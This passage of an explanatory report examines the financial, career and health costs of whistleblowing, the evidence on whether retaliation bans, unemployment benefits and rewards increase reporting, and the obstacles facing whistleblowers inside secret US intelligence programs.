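| Time spent on the case | 61 | 24 (about 40%) spent over 1,000 hours |
| Total cost, including lost income | 92 in the average | £216,987 each, or £24,817 a year |

A thousand hours is about half a year of full-time work. Respondents who had been out of work had spent an average of three and a half years without a job. The study also reports an average drop in earnings of 67%, but that figure is probably the share of respondents whose earnings fell. A third of the 60 had no drop, so the other 40 would have had to lose their entire income for the average to be 67%.

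A minority with very large losses pulls up the average cost. Only 42% of respondents had total costs above £100,000, and only 35% had costs above £20,000 a year. But all these figures may be too low, because the researchers seem to have counted the 32 people who gave no details of their earnings as having lost none. The people who reported lost earnings had average costs of £483,654, and if there were 40 of them, their costs make up nearly the whole total for all 92 respondents.

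The way Kenny and colleagues found participants could bias the results in either direction. They recruited first through advocacy groups, especially the Government Accountability Project in Washington, and then through personal contacts. They suggest their figures understate the harm, because people who know such groups probably get more help than other whistleblowers. The worst-off may also be too ill to take part or have signed settlements that forbid them to talk.

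But someone who loses her job and finds a better one within a month has little reason to contact an advocacy group. Suppose six of the ten dismissed people in the earlier example recover quickly and lose £5,000 a year each, while the other four each lose £55,000. The average loss is £25,000, but researchers who reach only those four will find an average of £55,000. Exaggeration is probably the larger problem, because these groups exist to help people in trouble.

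### What court records add

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used court records to find whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act. This American law lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud and keep part of the money recovered. Of 897 employees who had complained internally before suing, 37% said the company had fired them and 7% had quit.

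Estimates of the share of whistleblowers who lose their jobs depend heavily on the sample. In the 2010 federal survey, about 3% of identified reporters said their agency had fired them. The true share is probably higher, because the survey missed most people who had left, but it is unlikely to be close to the 63% that Kenny and colleagues found in a sample made up entirely of people who had lost their role.

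Dey and colleagues used profiles on a professional networking site to trace the careers of 89 whistleblowers who had filed lawsuits. On average, they had a gap of 1.1 years before their next job. The new job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. About eight years after filing, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they held at the accused company. These results may be too favorable, since people whose careers recovered are probably more likely to keep a public profile.

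The researchers then used public records to compare 86 of these whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age in similar positions at the same companies. The whistleblowers' estimated income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap was still there ten years after the lawsuit. They were also more likely to face court judgments and liens (legal claims on property for unpaid debts), mostly in the first year. They were no more likely to go bankrupt.

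"Income" here means the median income of the neighborhood where a person lives. A whistleblower who loses half her salary but stays in her house would show no loss, so the real loss could be much larger. This may partly explain why the average yearly cost in Kenny and colleagues' study, about $32,600, is five times as high. Their figure also includes legal and medical bills, and their sample excluded everyone who had kept their position.

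Rank also seems to matter, but the evidence is inconsistent. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a short summary of their research, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos report that most of the costs fell on rank-and-file employees. The full paper also reports income losses among middle managers, who had most of the judgments and liens. Senior managers lived in richer neighborhoods five years later, but none of the six whose careers the researchers traced had moved straight to an equally good job.

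Dey and colleagues put the expected reward for filing a lawsuit at about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than two decades. They assume that 18.5% of lawsuits settle, for $3.8 million on average, and that the whistleblower gets a fifth of the settlement. On those assumptions, about one whistleblower in five receives a reward, averaging $760,000, and the rest receive nothing. Those who are rewarded wait four years on average.

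### Blacklisting

Some whistleblowers can't find work because employers in their industry refuse to hire them. Of the 77 people who answered Kenny and colleagues' question about this, 71% said it had happened to them. Most of those said they had seen written proof, which is surprising, since an employer can refuse to hire someone by just not inviting them to an interview. About a third of all respondents had tried to retrain, at an average cost of £16,035.

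Half of the whistleblowers in the networking-site sample moved to a job at least as good as their old one, so blacklisting can't be universal. But 35% changed industry for their next job. Some of them may have done so because nobody in their own field would hire them, though others would have moved anyway.

American law offers whistleblowers limited help when they look for new jobs. *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply*, a law journal article, points out that civil rights statutes protect both job applicants and employees, while the best-known federal whistleblower statutes do not protect applicants. An accountant who exposes fraud at one company may therefore be able to sue that company for firing her, but not another for refusing to hire her.

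### Mental and physical health

Early studies found very high rates of illness. In Rothschild and Miethe's study, 84% of whistleblowers described severe depression or anxiety and 69% a decline in physical health, Rothschild told *Down To Earth* magazine in 2005. But many of them had asked a support group for advice. The psychiatrist Jean Lennane surveyed 35 Australian whistleblowers, most of whom had symptoms such as poor sleep, panic attacks and guilt. Jos, Tompkins and Hays studied a larger group of 161 in 1989. None of these studies used standard tests to compare whistleblowers' mental health with other people's.

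In *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers*, Van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues (2018) gave a short questionnaire to 27 people in the Netherlands who had reported wrongdoing outside their organization. They compared the answers with those of a group from a national survey that had the same mix of sex, age, education and family situation.

| Group | People | Severe mental health problems |
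|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | 27 | 44% |
| People with work disabilities | 194 | 34% |
| Cancer patients | 130 | 24% |
| Matched group | 135 | 7% |
| Physically healthy people | 200 | 4% |

The gap between whistleblowers and the matched group is too large to be due to chance. The researchers describe whistleblowers' mental health as similar to that of cancer patients because the difference was not statistically significant after they adjusted for age and other characteristics. But the study included only 27 whistleblowers, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

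In the study, 85% of the whistleblowers had severe anxiety, depression, distrust, agoraphobia or sleeping problems. "Severe" means a score in the top fifth of the general population, and a person needed such a score on only one of the five scales to be counted. If the five problems were unrelated, about two thirds of the public would be counted too (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). The true share is lower, because people with one problem often have others, but it is well above a fifth. Comparing each scale separately is fairer. For example, about half of the whistleblowers had severe depression, compared with 20% of the public.

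The study can't show how much of this illness came from reporting. All 27 participants were in contact with a support group or an official advice service, and nobody had measured their health before they reported. Van der Velden and colleagues think it highly unlikely that more than 80% were already ill. That is reasonable, but some may have been, and others may have suffered from the wrongdoing itself, as victims of bullying do. Despite these limits, *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites this small study on the psychological harm of whistleblowing.

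It is also unclear how far people recover. In Lennane (1995), *The canary down the mine*, the average number of symptoms fell from 5.3 when people blew the whistle to 3.6 when they answered the survey. The Dutch whistleblowers who had reported before 2012 were no healthier than those who had reported later, but with about 13 people in each group, only a very large difference would have shown up. To measure recovery, researchers would need to follow the same people for years, but Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, reviewed 34 studies and found that the field relies mainly on surveys taken at a single time.

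### Families and sources of support

Whistleblowers' families often suffer as well. Of the Dutch whistleblowers, 46% described very negative effects on family life, and 43% of those with a partner said the same about that relationship. One of Kenny and colleagues' interviewees had moved in with her parents at 53 and believed the stress had damaged their health too. Others described children having to change schools.

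Dey and colleagues, by contrast, found no more divorces among whistleblowers than among their matched coworkers. Both results can be true, because a marriage can suffer without ending in divorce and 86 pairs are too few to detect a modest increase.

A partner's support was critical for many of the people Kenny and colleagues interviewed, but some could not legally tell their family what they had reported. Other whistleblowers were another important source of help. Greaves and McGlone (2012) report in *The Health Consequences of Speaking Out* that members of Whistleblowers Australia also coped by telling their stories and seeing counselors. But in a study Edirisinghe and colleagues describe, help from government agencies and nonprofits did not significantly reduce bullying by coworkers.

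Finding good work may help whistleblowers' mental health most. About a quarter of Kenny and colleagues' survey respondents said their mental health had improved since they reported, and those who had made a positive career change were over five times as likely to say so. The career change may have improved their health, or healthier people may have found it easier to make one. Van der Velden and colleagues knew of no randomized trial of any treatment or support for whistleblowers, so we can't tell which kind of help works best.

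### Lawsuits and remedies

Whistleblowers who seek compensation may have to spend years in court. Janet Chandler, a Chicago psychologist, told her superiors at Cook County Hospital in 1995 that a $5 million federal research grant was being mismanaged. The hospital fired her several months later, and according to SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, she spent 12 years in lawsuits against it.

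A long legal case can make the other harms worse. A whistleblower without a salary has to pay a lawyer while her former employer can afford to wait, and if stress makes her ill, she will find it harder to work and to pursue the case. Some of the whistleblowers Kenny and colleagues interviewed settled because they could no longer bear the cost, and were disappointed to get neither an apology nor an admission of wrongdoing.

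Most whistleblowers who suffer serious harm receive no compensation. In 2021 A. J. Brown and Jane Olsen analyzed more than 1,300 Australian cases from 33 organizations, 29 of them in the public sector. More than half of the public-interest whistleblowers who had suffered serious repercussions received no remedy, according to Griffith University, and only 6% received compensation. Compensation went to 8% of those who had lost their jobs and 4% of those whose superiors agreed that they had experienced serious harassment, intimidation or harm.

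Weak allegations can't explain these results, because managers and governance staff had judged that these whistleblowers were right about the wrongdoing and deserved support. Some may have received confidential settlements that the managers didn't know about, but such settlements would have to be very common to change the overall results.

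## Whether legal protection and rewards increase reporting

Governments have tried to get more people to report wrongdoing by changing what a report costs them or what it achieves. They mostly use four instruments:

- *A ban on retaliation* forbids employers to punish someone for reporting, which should make punishment less likely.
- *Compensation afterward* gives a whistleblower who suffered retaliation back pay, damages or her old job, so that punishment costs her less.
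- *A reward for information* pays her a share of the money the government recovers, even if nobody retaliated.
- *A duty to run channels* obliges employers to set up a route for reports and to respond to them.

The observer described earlier values stopping a fraud at 100, expects to lose 30 by reporting it, and gives a report a 20% chance of success. She stays silent because her expected loss of 30 is more than her expected benefit of 20. She would report if a ban on retaliation or compensation brought her expected loss below 20, if a reward were worth more than 10 to her, or if a better reporting channel raised the chance of success above 30%.

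### What a ban on retaliation assumes

Laws against retaliation are meant to increase reporting by reducing observers' fear of punishment. They can do this only if employees know about the law, believe it will protect them, can win a case under it, and were afraid of something it covers.

In 1992, 67% of federal employees told the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) that they knew little or nothing about what they could do if someone retaliated, and 79% said their agency had never informed them of their rights. Congress later made training compulsory. In 2010, 55% agreed that their agency had educated them about their rights, and 24% disagreed. The two surveys asked different questions, but awareness probably improved. Reporting to people who could act hardly changed over the same period, so ignorance of the law can't have been the main obstacle.

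Information has a clearer effect when it shows that a regulator acts on reports. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA issued press releases about safety violations only if the penalty exceeded a threshold, so they compared counties where a violation led to a press release with counties in the same state where the penalty was too low for one. After a release, tips about other workplaces in the same industry and county rose by about 15%, but the effect disappeared after roughly six months.

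The increase came after releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing program or received news coverage. Only tips on related subjects rose, which suggests that workers had learned what counts as a violation. But the effect was concentrated in states with high union membership. Heese and Leonelli infer that information increases reporting less where workers have more reason to fear retaliation.

Many employees who know about a law doubt it will protect them. In 2010, 74% of federal employees who said their agency had educated them about their rights thought the protections were adequate, compared with 14% of those who said it had not. Training may have reassured people, or people who already trusted their agency may have remembered the training more favorably. Outside government, Heese and Leonelli cite a survey of almost 4,000 employees in which about half thought regulators were unwilling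 or unable to act against companies, and 59% believed they would be identified even if they reported anonymously.

### How often whistleblowers win

Whistleblowers have good reason to doubt that they would win a retaliation case. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of publicly traded companies a right to complain of retaliation, and many scholars considered it unusually strong. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined the Act's first three years and found that only 3.6% of whistleblowers won at the first administrative stage and 6.5% won on appeal to an administrative judge.

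Newer figures for a different law are lower still. In fiscal 2021, OSHA decided 2,263 retaliation complaints under the main workplace safety act. It dismissed 54% and found merit in only 21, or just under 1%, according to Carrier Management (2022). NELP's *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints* reports that during the pandemic, OSHA dismissed more than half of 1,744 COVID-related retaliation complaints without investigating them, and investigated and resolved only 2%.

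Some of these whistleblowers lost on procedural grounds. The workplace safety act gives them 30 days to complain, and Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, says this deadline led to the rejection of around 600 complaints between 2011 and 2014. An employee may not know by then why she lost her job, and she can't sue her employer herself under that act. According to the National Law Review, deadlines under other American statutes run up to 180 days, and the usual remedies include reinstatement, back pay and legal costs.

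A law can be useful even if few complaints under it succeed. Employers may settle the strongest claims, leaving weaker ones for officials to decide, and some complaints have no merit. Success rates also leave out cases where a manager obeyed the law and didn't retaliate. They are still a reasonable guide to whether the law would help an employee after she was dismissed. The law probably would not help her unless her employer settled.

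Even if whistleblowers could easily win retaliation cases, the law would not protect them from much of what they fear, such as shunning and verbal harassment, which are generally legal. A ban on retaliation also doesn't give observers a reason to report if they stay silent because they think nobody will act.

### Federal employees before and after new laws

Congress banned reprisals in 1978 and strengthened the ban in 1989. The MSPB's surveys allow a rough test of how reporting changed as the law did, and Miceli, Near and their coauthors used them as natural experiments in papers published in 1989 and 1999. About 70% of observers told nobody in both 1980 and 1983, compared with 40% in 1992, but the 1992 figure also counted telling a relative or coworker as telling someone. Perceived reprisals also rose.

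The changes to the questionnaire described earlier may explain much of the increase in both reporting and reprisal, so these increases are weak evidence that the stronger law encouraged people to report but failed to protect them when they did. No survey took place before the 1978 law, and there was no comparison group of similar employees whom the laws did not cover. Congress amended the law again in 1994, but the figures for reporting and reprisal in 2010 were close to those for 1992.

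The laws may have had more effect on how people responded to retaliation. Among those who perceived reprisal or a threat of it, the share who took no action fell from 45% in 1992 to 26% in 2010, and the share who complained to the Office of Special Counsel rose from 2% to 9%.

Miceli and colleagues concluded that protecting whistleblowers from specific, serious retaliation had "not proven very effective". They thought it would do more good to punish organizations that ignore reports and to press them to correct the wrongdoing.

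### Evidence that retaliation bans can work

The best evidence in favor of a ban comes from a study of injuries. American employers could traditionally dismiss a worker for any reason, but in the 1970s state courts began to recognize an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. In many states the exception came to protect workers who reported wrongdoing or claimed compensation for an injury. It spread from California alone in 1970 to 42 states by 1990. When a state adopted it depended on when a suitable case reached a willing judge, so the timing had little to do with local workplace safety.

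*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) used these differences in timing to compare states. Workplace injury rates fell by 11% to 13% after a state adopted the exception. There was no sign that injury rates in adopting states were already on a different trend, and the improvement lasted at least five years. It was larger among unionized employers, whose workers have more help using their rights.

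Whistleblower statutes passed by state legislatures had a weaker and less consistent effect. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to how much money workers could win. Workers who sued under the court-made exception could win punitive damages, which can be very large, while most statutes allowed only compensation for what the worker had lost. Statutes reduced injuries more in states where they imposed larger penalties. The main federal workplace safety act doesn't fine employers for retaliation. In a 1990 government report, fewer than 10% of OSHA's own inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

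This study measured injuries, not reports. Employers may have made workplaces safer because they expected more whistleblowing, or because they expected more compensation claims, which the same exception protected. The study therefore shows that a ban with serious penalties can change what employers do, but not how many more people report.

### Making dismissal less costly

If fear of losing their jobs keeps people from reporting, they should report more when losing a job costs them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits. These benefits reduce the financial harm of being fired, one of the worst forms of retaliation, but are otherwise unrelated to whistleblowing.

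When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties rose too, so many of the extra complaints were probably valid. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls. This fits the fear explanation well, since a general increase in complaining should also have appeared at firms with little retaliation.

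An earlier version, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise the number of complaints by 36.9%. No actual law does that, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on the effect of protection from dismissal than to a forecast. Unemployment benefits also don't help with shunning or blacklisting, which may keep other people silent.

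Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, found a similar pattern when benefits fell. After North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance program by half, the selectivity of sexual harassment charges rose by more than 30%, meaning that the charges people still filed were more likely to be strong. Some victims with less certain cases had apparently decided that filing was now too risky.

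Together, these studies are more convincing than surveys that ask people why they kept quiet. They show that the cost of losing a job affects real complaints, which conflicts with the earlier finding that the threat of retaliation is unrelated to actual reporting. Both findings can be right if whistleblowers in workplaces where the threat is high are unusually determined. A survey would then find many whistleblowers in those workplaces even though the threat had deterred other people.

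### Paying for information

The largest test of rewards is the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers keep up to 30% of what the government recovers. Congress made the rewards more generous in 1986. According to Miceli and colleagues, whistleblowers had reported about six false claims a year before then. By 2004, they had filed more than 3,000 cases. The same reform also raised the damages that companies had to pay and made it easier to bring a case, so the larger rewards alone can't explain the increase.

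In a study of corporate fraud across industries, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds where the False Claims Act could bring them a reward and 14% where it could not (cited in Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, *Motivating Whistleblowers*, 2020). But the industries differ in other ways. For example, false bills may be easier for hospital staff to spot than false valuations are for bank staff.

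Dey and colleagues dealt with this problem by using three federal appeals court decisions that made whistleblowing under the Act more profitable. The decisions strengthened whistleblowers' bargaining position in settlements or increased the damages or penalties they could share in. Each decision applied only to district courts in that appeals court's region, so the researchers could compare those courts with others before and after it. They used more than 5,000 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed from 1994 to 2012.

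| Outcome | Change where incentives increased |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits filed | 6.9% more |
| Length of the Justice Department's investigation | 36.5% longer |
| Share of lawsuits the Justice Department joined | Up by about 3% |
| Share of lawsuits that settled | Up by 3% |
| Share of whistleblowers who complained internally first | No fall found |

With the extra money on offer, the government dismissed fewer cases quickly and settled more, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract people with worthless claims. Whistleblowers also kept using internal channels, although critics of such programs had predicted they would abandon them to protect a reward. An earlier paper by Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) had given critics some support, since only half of the whistleblowers had complained internally first and only 30% of cases settled. But those averages can't show what the rewards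 changed.

The increase in lawsuits was modest, and the study can't show whether rewards affect complaints that never reach a court. Rewards of this kind also depend on recovering money. A nurse who exposes $10 million in false bills may receive a large reward, but there may be no money to share with a mechanic who reports a missing safety guard, even if the report saves a life.

Few federal employees in the 2010 survey said a cash award would encourage them to report, but this doesn't contradict the evidence from lawsuits. Some respondents may not have wanted to admit an interest in money, and a reward needs to persuade only a few more people to have a visible effect on reporting. A reward also helps people who already want to report but can't pay a lawyer, because a lawyer may take the case for a share of the proceeds.

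### Whether money drives out better motives

Some economists and psychologists worry that paying people to do the right thing can weaken their moral reasons for doing it, an effect known as crowding out. A whistleblower might also fear that accepting a reward will make her look greedy. In Feldman and Lobel's experiment, a reward could make people more willing to report misconduct that didn't greatly offend them, but it could be unnecessary or even reduce reporting when the misconduct did offend them.

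Butler and colleagues tested the same worry with real payments in a laboratory experiment with 471 participants. Each "firm" had a manager and two employees. The manager could break the rules to bring in money that the firm shared, at the expense of six other participants who played the public. Reporting this cost the employee 5 units and the manager 14. In some sessions the whistleblower received a reward of 10 units, and in some the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the manager's conduct had cost them money.

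In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, rewards increased reporting without substantially weakening people's desire for approval as a motive. Expecting to be judged by the public made people more likely to report when the public could see the harm, and less likely when it could not. Publicity may therefore help someone who exposes poisoned water more than someone who exposes an obscure accounting trick. Butler and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Schmolke and Utikal in which even modest rewards made people more likely to report.

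We can learn little from these sessions about how large a reward would have to be to make up for the loss of a career. But they weaken the claim that paying whistleblowers generally backfires. Feldman and Lobel's respondents judged hypothetical cases, while the studies that used real money or real lawsuits found increases in reporting.

### What a rise in reports can mean

Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports in the year before a new law and 150 in the year after. The law may have made people more willing to report, but wrongdoing may also have increased, or the law may have attracted weak and false claims. The results of investigations help distinguish these explanations.

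| Why reports rose | Number that investigators confirm | Share that investigators confirm |
|---|---|---|
| More wrongdoing | Rises | About the same |
| More willingness to report | Rises | The same or somewhat lower |
| More weak claims | About the same | Falls |

The share of reports that investigators confirm can fall even if the law is working, because people with less proof may now dare to come forward. If they confirmed 50 of the first 100 reports and 65 of the next 150, the share fell from 50% to 43%, but investigators found 15 more cases. Researchers can't easily tell from investigation results whether people have become more willing to report or wrongdoing has increased, so they also need a separate measure of the harm. Heese and Leonelli had data on injuries. After OSHA's press releases, inspectors found more violations, and injuries fell over the following two years.

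A law can also reduce reporting by deterring misconduct, since there is less to report if employers behave better because they expect whistleblowers. Chicago Booth describes research by Heemin Lee suggesting that state reward laws and a similar federal program for financial fraud can deter fraud in this way.

False reports are a particular concern when the law protects whistleblowers from dismissal, because an employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could accuse her employer of fraud to make herself harder to fire. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, studied this in a laboratory experiment. Protection led to more reporting, as they expected, but it didn't deter misconduct or improve its detection.

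The 2017 version, *Whistle-Blower Protection*, explains how this could happen. When believing that something was wrong was enough to qualify for protection, participants made more truthful reports but also more false ones. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, so offenders had less to fear. A stricter rule that tied protection to the facts reduced the problem. The 2020 version adds that weak claims weren't the only reason detection failed to improve.

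Honest employees outside the laboratory often lack proof, so a stricter rule that protects only those who turn out to be right would give cautious people another reason to stay silent. Deliberately false reports may also be less common at work than in an experiment that makes them profitable. Whistleblower Network News' *Major Study Busts the Myth of the 'Vengeful Whistleblower'* (2021) cites a KPMG survey in which only 4% of 700 German companies said they had received deliberately false or vengeful reports. However, the outlet campaigns for whistleblowers, and companies can't recognize every false report.

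### Making employers run channels

Moberly preferred laws that create a channel for reports over laws that only forbid retaliation. Sarbanes-Oxley creates one by having an independent committee of the company's board receive complaints. Miceli and colleagues agreed with the idea but found the early results disappointing. Employers tend to do little unless the law is specific. In a 1990s survey of large American companies, very few had created internal channels in response to new state whistleblower laws.

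The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires organizations with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and normally tell the reporter within three months what they have done about it. It bans retaliation but, as Dey and colleagues point out, doesn't oblige member states to offer rewards.

There is little evidence on whether the Directive has increased reporting, and good evidence will be hard to get. Many member states adopted it late, and each adopted channels and protections together, so a rise in reports wouldn't show which had worked. Counting new channels would be a poor measure of its effect, since organizations with stronger written policies did not handle reports any better in Brown's Australian and New Zealand survey. The requirement to reply is more promising, because many reporters in that survey never learned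 what had happened to their report.

### American protection in 2026

American agencies that once concentrated on protecting whistleblowers now increasingly pay for tips, according to Mondaq's *New Whistleblower Rules Encourage a Nation of Paid Informants*. Meanwhile, the system that protects federal employees has come under strain.

A federal employee who suffers reprisal for whistleblowing can file an "individual right of action" appeal with the Merit Systems Protection Board. According to the Board's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), its regional judges closed 512 such appeals in the year to September 2025. They dismissed 64% and decided only 94 (18%) on the merits, while the other 17% settled. The report doesn't include the number of those 94 that the employee won. Across all types of appeal, judges reversed the agency in 12.5% of merits decisions. If whistleblowers did about as well,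 only about a dozen won outright, though the 88 who settled may also have got something they wanted.

The Board's independence is also in doubt. Congress gave its three members seven-year terms and allowed the president to remove them only for cause. In a case brought by Cathy Harris, a former member, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the president may remove them at will. In a 2026 brief asking the Supreme Court to review that decision, the Government Accountability Project argued that it defeats the purpose of the whistleblower law. A whistleblower may accuse the president's own appointees, and the president can now fire the Board members who judge her case for an unwelcome ruling.

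In its brief, the Government Accountability Project also objects to a September 2025 Justice Department opinion that it says instructs the Board how to rule in pending dismissal cases. It adds that the Board's caseload has grown to four times its usual size while its staff has shrunk. The organization represents whistleblowers and is suing the administration over the civil service, so it isn't neutral, but the Board's own report confirms a surge in appeals, mostly over staff cuts. The 2025 figures can't show whether the Board's loss of independence has changed any rulings. That loss could discourage reporting anyway, because employees decide whether to report based on what they expect the Board to do.

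Protection also depends on whom an employee tells. In a 2011 case that the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board describes, a doctor at a veterans' hospital sent patients' records to members of Congress and to people outside the government to show that veterans were receiving poor care. The law protected the disclosure to Congress but not the other disclosures. Federal employees are sometimes protected when they go to the press, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an agency's regulations can't remove protection from a disclosure that no statute forbids. Classified information falls under separate rules. Miceli and colleagues found in 2009 that no state whistleblower statute named the media as a proper recipient.

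Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that the law should protect a warning whatever channel the worker chooses, because American law now punishes people for reporting to the wrong audience. The counterargument is that a regulator can check a claim before it harms anyone, while a newspaper story can ruin an innocent company or expose patients' private records. Restricting reports to the press is easier to defend where an official recipient is independent and likely to act. An employee who doubts both has to either report to a recipient she doesn't trust or go to the press and risk losing legal protection.

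## Reporting from inside secret government programs

The best-known American statistics on whistleblowing leave out the most secretive agencies. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's 1983 survey excluded the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, because they fell outside the Board's mandate. An appendix to *What Happens to Federal Employees Who Report Illegal or Wasteful Activities*, a chapter of the Board's report on the survey, explains the exclusion. We therefore can't use the survey to estimate how often intelligence staff report wrongdoing.

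The available evidence consists of complaint counts published by inspectors general, official reviews of how agencies handled claims of reprisal, and histories of individual programs. Like court records, the counts and reviews miss people who saw wrongdoing but did not report it. The histories rely heavily on memoirs, in which people describe their motives long after the events.

### How secrecy changes the decision

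Secret programs divide information into compartments, so each person learns only what their work requires. Suppose a government secretly builds a biological weapon that a treaty forbids. Two hundred staff build fermentation tanks, 50 grow bacteria and 20 test spray nozzles. Each job could belong to a vaccine or pesticide project, and only ten managers know what the combined work is for. In an ordinary company, some of the other 270 would talk to each other about their work. Compartment rules forbid this, so only the ten managers can judge the whole program, and the government probably chose them partly for their commitment to it.

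Compartments also make suspicions easier to dismiss. An employee who sees something that looks illegal may assume that a lawyer with wider access has approved it, or that the justification is in a compartment she isn't cleared for, and she has no way to check.

An employee who is convinced of wrongdoing in a secret program may be unable to prove it. Taking classified documents home is a crime, so she can usually only tell an investigator where to look. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes a complaint that intelligence employees had abused their authority. The inspector general decided that it did not meet the legal test for an urgent complaint to Congress, partly because the complainant had no firsthand knowledge of the officials' intent and no supporting documents or witnesses. More evidence arrived after the 14-day review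 had ended. The allegation may have been wrong, but an honest employee in a secret program could easily have the same gaps in her evidence.

Many people would discuss such a decision with a colleague, a spouse or a lawyer. In a secret program, all of them would need a security clearance (official permission to see classified information) and a work-related reason to see this information. In one recent case, according to The Debrief, a whistleblower's lawyer had no access to the complaint's contents. Secrecy may also keep someone in a compartment from ever learning that anyone else has objected, and students in the Palermo experiment refused far more often after hearing two other people refuse.

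Anyone who receives a report about a secret program needs clearance too. Russell Tice, an intelligence analyst whom NSA had fired, wanted to tell Congress about some highly restricted programs. CQ Researcher's *Protecting Whistleblowers* (2006) describes a letter in which the agency told him that no member or employee of the congressional intelligence committees had clearance to hear about them. The agency also said he must first tell NSA and the Defense Department what he wanted to say. Tice therefore could not lawfully take his concerns to the committees meant to oversee such programs without going through the agencies he wanted to report.

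Some staff may not know that they are allowed to report. American law requires government secrecy agreements to state that they don't override employees' rights to communicate with Congress or report to an inspector general. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) found that the template for the electronic agreements that staff accept before entering a compartment lacked this statement. Of five other agreements that NSA had written, four did not mention whistleblower protection. Many employees probably know their rights anyway, because NSA also trains them every year on how to report.

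### American intelligence channels

Intelligence employees can take a complaint to their own agency's inspector general or to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, whose office covers 18 agencies and departmental units. If they want to tell Congress, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out a route:

1. The employee gives the complaint to the inspector general and says that she intends to tell Congress.
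2. The inspector general decides whether it is an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, and has 14 days to judge whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies and has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
4. If it is urgent but doesn't appear credible, the employee can still send it to the committees through the inspector general, following the Director's security guidance.

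The Director has a role in both routes, even when the complaint is about the Director. In May 2025 the inspector general received a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director. According to CNN reporter Bertrand (2026), it claimed that someone had restricted a highly classified report "for political purposes" and that an intelligence agency's lawyer had failed to report a potential crime. The group Whistleblower Aid accused Gabbard of hiding intelligence from Congress for nearly eight months, The Debrief reports. Her spokeswoman denied any wrongdoing and said the previous inspector general had found that the allegations against Gabbard did not appear credible. Even if that finding was right, a whistleblower who accuses the Director depends on the Director for security guidance.

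Few people have used this route. In the law's first ten years, inspectors general received ten complaints under it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Whistleblower Law Has Been Used Infrequently*. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community alone received seven, but none reached Congress in that period. Three didn't meet the definition of an urgent concern, two came from people the law didn't cover, one complainant withdrew, and one case was still open.

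These results don't show that the office suppressed seven serious warnings, since one of the three rejected complaints was about how an agency had handled an employment dispute. But the law's limits could exclude a serious case. One of the two ineligible complainants alleged that a defense contractor had misused top secret information to make products for foreign militaries. The complainant's employer wasn't part of the intelligence community, so the inspector general referred the matter to other investigators.

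The same office received 318 complaints of all kinds during those six months. That total is weak evidence of how willing intelligence staff are to report, since 101 came from the general public and only 31 from CIA and NSA employees. Those employees can also go to their own inspectors general, so the small number isn't evidence that they don't report problems.

Even a willing inspector general can have trouble investigating. The law entitles the office to direct access to all the information it needs, but the office lacks the technical means to reach most records outside the Director's own organization. It often has to request them through units that are run by the people under investigation or work closely with them. The office acknowledges that this creates opportunities for concealment.

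Employees also have to believe that the inspector general is independent. In 2010, federal workers trusted inspectors general more than Congress or the media to protect their identity. But *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump has since fired nearly 20 inspectors general across the government. An employee with a complaint about senior officials may now wonder whether an inspector general who investigates it will keep the job.

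### Losing a security clearance

An intelligence analyst who loses her clearance for reporting wrongdoing can't do classified work for any agency or contractor, which may rule out nearly every job that uses her skills. An accountant fired for reporting fraud can still apply to other firms. The analyst's managers can cite doubts about her judgment or reliability without accusing her of disloyalty, and much of the evidence may be secret.

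Clearance decisions are unusually hard to challenge in court. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. The main federal whistleblower statute also excludes the NSA. PPD-19, a directive President Obama signed in 2012, forbids intelligence agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure, and Congress later wrote similar protection into law. Employees first complain to their own agency. If they lose, they can ask the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community to convene a panel of three inspectors general from other agencies.

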